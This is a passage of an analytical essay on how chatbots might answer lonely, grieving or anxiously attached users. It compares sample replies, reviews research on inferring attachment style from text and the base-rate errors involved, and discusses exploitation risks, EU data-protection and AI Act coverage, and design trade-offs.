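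If the user says they have nobody to tell, repeating the suggestion would be unkind. The model could help them find one low-risk way to meet people, such as a weekly class where nobody expects much conversation, and keep talking with them in the meantime.

**"Can you be my mom for a minute? I just want her to say goodnight."**

| Kind of reply | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing | "Hello, sweetheart, it's Mom. I've missed you so much. Come and talk to me every night." |
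| Cold | "I cannot impersonate people who have died. Grief counseling may be helpful." |
| Better | "I'm so sorry. I can write a goodnight in her voice, though it would be my guess at her words. How did she usually say it? If it feels wrong, tell me and I'll stop." |

This is the hardest of the four. Role-play isn't a lie when the user has asked for it. The bereaved people in Manning and colleagues' study saw risks in it as well as comfort, but an adult who wants to hear one goodnight has a good claim to make that decision.

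The reinforcing reply goes beyond the request by presenting the mother as still there, missing her child and wanting nightly visits. The better reply says a single goodnight and uses the user's own memories instead of inventing new ones. Speaking about the mother instead of as her would probably not remove the risk, since mourners may treat the narrator as the dead person anyway.

The answer should change if the user seems to believe that their mother is really present, or if the user comes back every night and gets more distressed. The model could then suggest writing to her instead, or talking about her with someone who knew her. No study has established when a comforting ritual starts to prolong grief.

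**"Can you make this email to my boss sound professional? I haven't slept much since the split, so it's a mess."**

| Kind of reply | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing | "Oh no, I'm so sorry! Forget the email. Tell me everything. How are you really feeling?" |
| Cold | The edited email and nothing else |
| Better | The edited email, followed by: "I kept it short so you don't have to explain anything. Sorry about the split and the bad nights. If it would help, I can work out with you what else could wait this week." |

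The user asked for an email to be edited and mentioned the breakup only to explain the mess. The reinforcing reply turns the conversation to the breakup and presses the user for details they haven't offered. Ignoring the remark is safer, but it could confirm a guarded person's belief that mentioning such things is pointless.

The model should first complete the task the user asked for, then acknowledge the user's personal remark and offer practical help that the user can ignore without being rude. If the user ignores the offer, the model should drop the subject. This approach suits avoidant people, but the model doesn't need to guess anyone's attachment style to use it. If the remark hinted at suicide, the model should ask about it directly, however casual the remark was.

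### What researchers have tested on users

| Recommendation | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Be warm | Month-long trial: more attachment, no measurable gain in emotional or social health |
| Don't pressure users who say goodbye | Experiments: pressure kept people talking longer and made some angry |
| Help users prepare to talk to someone | One experiment: more people had the conversation |
| Offer support instead of repeated reassurance | One experiment with human partners, none with chatbots |
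| Limit simulations of the dead | 16 people tried two versions, but nobody tested the limits |
| Be honest about what the model is, refer users to people, respond to patterns | No trial of these replies with companionship-seeking users |

Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companion apps for teenagers take account of attachment, show respectful empathy and make it easy to leave. The recommendations address problems that teenagers described in posts about overusing Character.AI, but the researchers haven't tested them either.

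A trial of the replies themselves would be fairly simple. Researchers could recruit adults who already talk to a chatbot for company and randomly assign them to a model whose replies to messages like these are reinforcing, reserved, or warm but honest. They would need to measure distress right after the reply and again an hour later, count how often participants asked for the same reassurance over the following weeks, and find out whether participants had talked to anyone else about what was bothering them.

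## Should a model adapt to a user's attachment style?

A model should probably adapt to what users do and ask for, without guessing their attachment style. Therapists adjust to clients' attachment styles, but there is little evidence on how best to do it. Guesses based on text are too inaccurate to guide how a chatbot treats an individual, though they may be accurate enough to help a company exploit people.

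### The case for tailoring

One level of warmth is unlikely to suit both a woman who fears abandonment and a man who dislikes closeness. If a chatbot ends every conversation about a hard day with "I'm here whenever you need me," the woman may find this so soothing that she comes back every night to hear it, while the man may find it cloying and close the app, although he would have welcomed help planning the next day.

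Wang and colleagues recommend different designs for anxious and avoidant users. For anxious users, they recommend that chatbots set boundaries when a practical conversation turns emotional, answer honestly instead of agreeing, and encourage contact with people who can return the user's affection. A chatbot could also borrow from attachment-based therapy, for instance by coaching the user through a short grounding exercise before continuing an upsetting conversation. For avoidant users, who trusted ChatGPT less, they recommend step-by-step explanations and sources that users can check, so that users build their own skills. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which offers design guidance on companion chatbots for teenagers, also recommends fitting replies to people's different needs, but warns against using this responsiveness to exploit vulnerability.

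Nobody appears to have tested a chatbot that tailors its replies to users' attachment styles, and it isn't clear that users need one. In the Kai trial, anxiously attached students benefited more than others from a chatbot that was not tailored to attachment style. Much of the advice for anxious users would also suit avoidant users, and vice versa, since both should get clear explanations and honest answers.

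### What therapists do

A therapist can match a client's attachment style by staying close to someone who wants closeness and keeping some distance from someone who doesn't. The therapist can instead counterbalance the style by gently encouraging the opposite tendency.

Therapists have some reason to adapt to a client's attachment style, at least when the client is anxiously attached. *Attachment Style* (2011), a meta-analysis of 14 studies with 1,467 clients, found that clients high in attachment anxiety had worse outcomes after therapy (d = .46, a moderate effect). Attachment avoidance was unrelated to outcome. These findings don't show that anxiously attached clients would have done better with a different approach.

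The best-known evidence for counterbalancing comes from *Effective Treatment Relationships for Persons with Serious Psychiatric Disorders* (Tyrrell, Dozier and colleagues, 1999), which studied 54 clients with conditions such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder and their 21 case managers. It assessed how strongly each person tended to deactivate attachment needs. Clients who deactivated more had better working relationships and functioned better with case managers who deactivated less, and vice versa.

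The study had only 21 case managers, so a few unusually good ones could have influenced the result. It also concerns the case managers' own attachment, whereas a chatbot would have to adapt its manner to each user. Later research is mixed. *Significant Differences in Personality Styles of Securely and Insecurely Attached Psychotherapists* calls the findings on therapists' attachment and the working relationship inconclusive, although one review of 11 studies found signs that the combination of client and therapist matters. According to *Matching Patient and Therapist Anaclitic–Introjective Personality Configurations Matters for Psychotherapy Outcomes*, research is also inconsistent on whether similar or opposite pairs do better.

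*Attachment Theory and the Psychotherapy Relationship* (Mallinckrodt, 2015) draws on interviews with 12 experienced therapists to describe in more detail how therapists regulate "therapeutic distance", roughly how much closeness they offer. With an anxious client, the therapist gradually increases the distance, as far as the client's frustration allows, so that the client experiences growing autonomy. With an avoidant client, the therapist gradually reduces it, as far as the client's anxiety allows. An article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy suggests building an anxious client's autonomy by having the client write a compassionate letter to themselves, to learn to provide some of the comfort they seek from others.

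If Mallinckrodt is right, good therapists partly match a client's attachment style and partly counterbalance it. They begin at an emotional distance the client can tolerate and gradually change it. He calls the evidence for his model preliminary.

This would be hard for a chatbot to copy. A therapist can see a client stiffen and ask about it next week, but when a chatbot moves too fast, the only sign may be that the user stops writing. Mallinckrodt also reports that clients' anxiety or avoidance in other relationships doesn't correspond closely to how they relate to their therapist. The same is probably true of chatbots, since Yang and Oshio found only a weak correlation between anxiety toward people and anxiety toward AI. So even a chatbot that correctly identified a user's attachment style could wrongly predict how that user would respond to it.

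### Can a model recognize attachment from text?

Anxious people word their messages to ChatGPT slightly differently from other people, but Wang and colleagues stress that they found differences between groups and did not classify individuals.

Bredgaard, Trinhammer and Bassignana (2025), in *The Language of Attachment*, tried to classify individuals by attachment style. They used transcripts of 78 therapy sessions, each with a different patient. Trained coders had labeled each transcript secure, avoidant or preoccupied (an older name for anxious). Coding a one-hour session takes an expert about 90 minutes, so a reliable program would save a lot of work. They trained five versions of a small language model on what the patients said, then tested them on passages from 12 sessions the models had not seen.

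| Method | Passages classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Five models, on average | 59.6% |
| Majority vote of the five models | 67.4% |
| Always answering "preoccupied" | 61.8% |

On average, the models did slightly worse than a program that gives everyone the same label. The majority vote did better overall, but it correctly labeled only 13.6% of the avoidant patients' passages and labeled most of the rest preoccupied. Bredgaard and colleagues think the most harmful error is to confuse these two insecure groups, because therapists approach the two groups in almost opposite ways.

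The small models date from 2019, and current models would probably do better. In *Chatting Up Attachment*, Soares, McCurdy and colleagues (2024) got around the shortage of transcripts by having GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus play 60 invented adults in simulated attachment interviews. Classifiers trained on these interviews did about as well as classifiers trained on real ones. But the researchers tested the classifiers on only nine people, all of whom had answered questions designed to reveal attachment, which someone asking a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet would not have done.

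Researchers have done more work on the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and emotional stability. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained models to sort users into three levels of each trait. The models did better than chance in several cases. Conversations about relationships and personal reflection were especially useful for predicting extraversion. According to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), accuracy was at most 61% and improved with longer histories. The models were relatively good at predicting emotional stability, which is probably the closest of the five traits to attachment anxiety.

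Other results range from poor to good. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The models' estimates correlated with the participants' own answers at .27 at most, but were highly consistent when the researchers repeated the test. A company could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy. By contrast, *Assessing personality using zero shot generative AI scoring* found that seven commercial models' ratings, based on video diaries and streams of thought, agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as or better than other people's ratings do.

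The difference may be partly because Zhu and colleagues used a questionnaire with only two items per trait, which makes any correlation look weaker. The model's behavior in the conversation also matters. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), GPT-4's estimates correlated with self-reported traits at .44 on average when it was told to draw out relevant information, .22 when it was told to keep the conversation natural, and .12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. A chatbot would therefore have to steer the conversation to build an accurate profile, and users might not realize that they were taking a personality test.

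### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose that 20% of users are highly anxious and that a classifier is right 70% of the time, both for them and for everyone else. Among 1,000 users, the results would be:

| | Flagged as anxious | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly anxious | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Of the 380 people flagged, only 140 are highly anxious:

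140 / 380 ≈ 37%

Most flags are wrong because the classifier can wrongly flag four times as many people as it can correctly flag. It would have to be right 80% of the time for half of its flags to be correct. If it were right 90% of the time, about 69% of its flags would be correct.

Seventy percent accuracy may be too high an estimate for ordinary chats. In Wang and colleagues' data, attachment anxiety correlated with emotional wording at .31. If both follow a bell curve, a classifier that used only this wording would be right about 61% of the time for each group, and only about 28% of its flags would be correct. A model that reads whole conversations has more evidence, but nobody has shown how much more accurate it would be.

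The 20% figure is itself rough. Wang and colleagues take it from Hazan and Shaver's 1987 three-paragraph test. Attachment anxiety has no natural cutoff, so a company could make its group of "highly anxious" users as large or small as it liked.

Whether it is enough for 37% of flags to be correct depends on what the chatbot does with them. In this example, it wrongly flags 240 users for every 140 it flags correctly. Tailoring therefore does more good than harm only if the average benefit to a correctly flagged user is more than about 1.7 times the average harm to a wrongly flagged one (240 / 140). An optional grounding exercise might meet that condition because users who don't need it can ignore it, but making the chatbot noticeably more distant probably wouldn't.

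### Accurate enough to exploit

A classifier with these errors may be too inaccurate to help anyone, but a company could still use it to profit from anxious users. The flagged group contains almost twice the usual proportion of highly anxious people (37% instead of 20%), and showing an advertisement to the wrong person costs very little.

Wang and colleagues imagine a chatbot that detects when a user badly needs reassurance and then shows a message limit or a paywall. They don't report that any company does this, but many companion apps earn more when users become attached. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) also point out in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* that OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on the context of conversations. A company could also use this kind of detection to decide which users get a needy message from the chatbot when they say goodbye.

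Users can do little to prevent such inferences, because they can't easily remove the emotional tone from everything they write. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, removed messages in which people stated their age, gender or similar facts from the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model could still often infer users' country and gender from what remained, and most of the information needed for this was in the first 5% of a person's history.

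People don't necessarily mind being profiled. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences from their own chats. The users were generally more curious than distressed, and objected mainly when an inference misrepresented them or when they thought the system shouldn't know it. They were fairly comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, but much less so with advertisers and outside apps. But the group was small, and its members had agreed to hand over their chat histories. People might also react more strongly to "you fear being abandoned" than to a guess about their job.

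Errors would affect some groups more than others. Zaman and Garimella's model relied on stereotypes, such as treating technical topics as male. It misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A model that guessed attachment in this way might flag secure women who write expressively and miss anxious men who write tersely. Better training data might not solve the problem, because attachment questionnaires can be biased too. Mallinckrodt notes that the ECR appears to overestimate insecurity among people from Taiwan, and perhaps elsewhere in East Asia, where couples show affection differently. A classifier trained on ECR scores could reproduce this bias.

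A label can also become out of date. Attachment scores for romantic partners correlate at about .65 over a month. Even if a company gave every user the full questionnaire and labeled the most anxious fifth "highly anxious," only about 53% of that group would still be in the top fifth a month later, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. A man whose chatbot labels him anxious during a divorce may still be treated as anxious after he has recovered.

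### What European law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers an attachment label linked to a user's account, even if the user never mentioned attachment. As adopted in 2016, the regulation applies to any information about an identifiable person. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as behavior or interests, which includes inferring an attachment style. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the GDPR too narrowly when they say that it and the EU's AI Act focus mainly on personal information that people state explicitly.

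The company would therefore need a legal basis for the profiling and would have to tell users about it. Users could ask to see their data. They could also object to its use for direct marketing, and the company would then have to stop using it for that purpose.

The GDPR gives stronger protection to sensitive data, such as health data, which companies can usually process only with explicit consent or under another specific exception. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection can cover information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact. Attachment anxiety is not a diagnosis, so it is unclear whether a label for it would qualify. A label such as "probably depressed" would be much more likely to qualify. The GDPR's special rules on fully automated decisions apply only when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and a change in a chatbot's tone probably doesn't.

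The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, only partly covers the exploitation of a user's attachment style. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm, but that list doesn't include attachment anxiety. A separate ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques could apply to a chatbot that exploits someone's fear of abandonment, but only if it materially distorts their behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Spending twenty dollars at a paywall might not count as significant harm. The Act also restricts emotion recognition, but defines it as inference from biometric data such as a face or voice, so the restrictions don't cover typed messages.

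Wang and colleagues propose that regulators either ban the commercial use of psychological profiles or make companies disclose them. They favor a visible notice and a dashboard where users can see and correct what the system has inferred about them. This would be better than secret profiling, but seeing the label "anxiously attached" on a dashboard could upset users or confirm their worst beliefs about themselves. With the classifier above, most of the users given that label would not be anxiously attached.

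### Four designs

| Design | Accuracy | Privacy | Likely error with an anxious user | Likely error with an avoidant user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One careful default | No guess to get wrong, but an imperfect fit | Nothing extra to infer or store | Too much comfort over many months | Slightly too personal |
| Response to signals | Good for open behavior, poor for silence | Low risk within one chat, higher with memory | Mistakes a genuine question for reassurance-seeking | Doesn't notice that the user is holding back |
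| Settings the user chooses | Captures what users want, which may not be what helps | The user decides what to reveal | Unlimited reassurance on request | A distance that never narrows |
| Inferred profile | Most flags wrong in the example above | A sensitive record the user may not know about | Treated as avoidant, and feels rejected | Treated as anxious, and feels crowded |

In Kirk and colleagues' trials, moderately warm models created the most attachment, so a default tone that compromises between anxious and avoidant users could be the riskiest. A safer default would depend more on what the model says than on its tone, as in the sample replies given earlier.

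Responding to signals suits anxious users best. If someone asks for the fourth time in one night whether their partner still loves them, the model can help them wait for an answer without knowing whether their fear of abandonment is recent or dates from childhood. The base-rate problem is much smaller because the model is responding to behavior it can see. It can still misjudge the reason, since people also repeat a question because the first answer was unclear, but that mistake does little harm if the model asks before assuming.

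Avoidant users are harder to identify from their messages because they show their avoidance mostly by what they leave out. A short message could come from someone hiding distress or someone typing on a bus. But the practical, undemanding replies that make a good default already suit avoidant users fairly well.

A model needs memory to detect that someone asks the same question every night, and a record of those questions is sensitive even if it doesn't label the user's attachment style. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends letting users control what a companion remembers, and warns against using shared history to create dependency. Users could, for example, let the model count repeated requests for a week and then forget them.

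Settings respect adults' choices and involve no guessing, but they tend to match the chatbot to the user's attachment style. An anxious person may choose the most reassuring version and an avoidant person the most distant, whereas Mallinckrodt's therapists would slowly move both the other way. Settings for particular behaviors may work better than settings for overall warmth. While calm, a user could ask the chatbot to point out when they are seeking the same reassurance again, or never to ask about their feelings unless they raise them. They should be able to change these settings later, though perhaps not instantly when they are upset late at night.

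An inferred profile is the hardest of the four to justify. A company with a good reason to know someone's attachment style could ask, using a short questionnaire that takes only a few minutes. A therapy chatbot supervised by clinicians might reasonably offer one, explain how it will use the answers, and repeat it every so often. But its developers should first test whether tailored replies help people more than good untailored ones.

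Banning stored profiles would not stop all tailoring, because language models adjust their replies to the text they receive. Someone who writes "sorry to bother you again, I know this is stupid" may get a softer answer than someone who writes "fix this", even if the system stores no label for either user. Developers could check for this by sending a model the same request many times in both tones and comparing how much reassurance, practical help and encouragement to spend time with other people each version gets.
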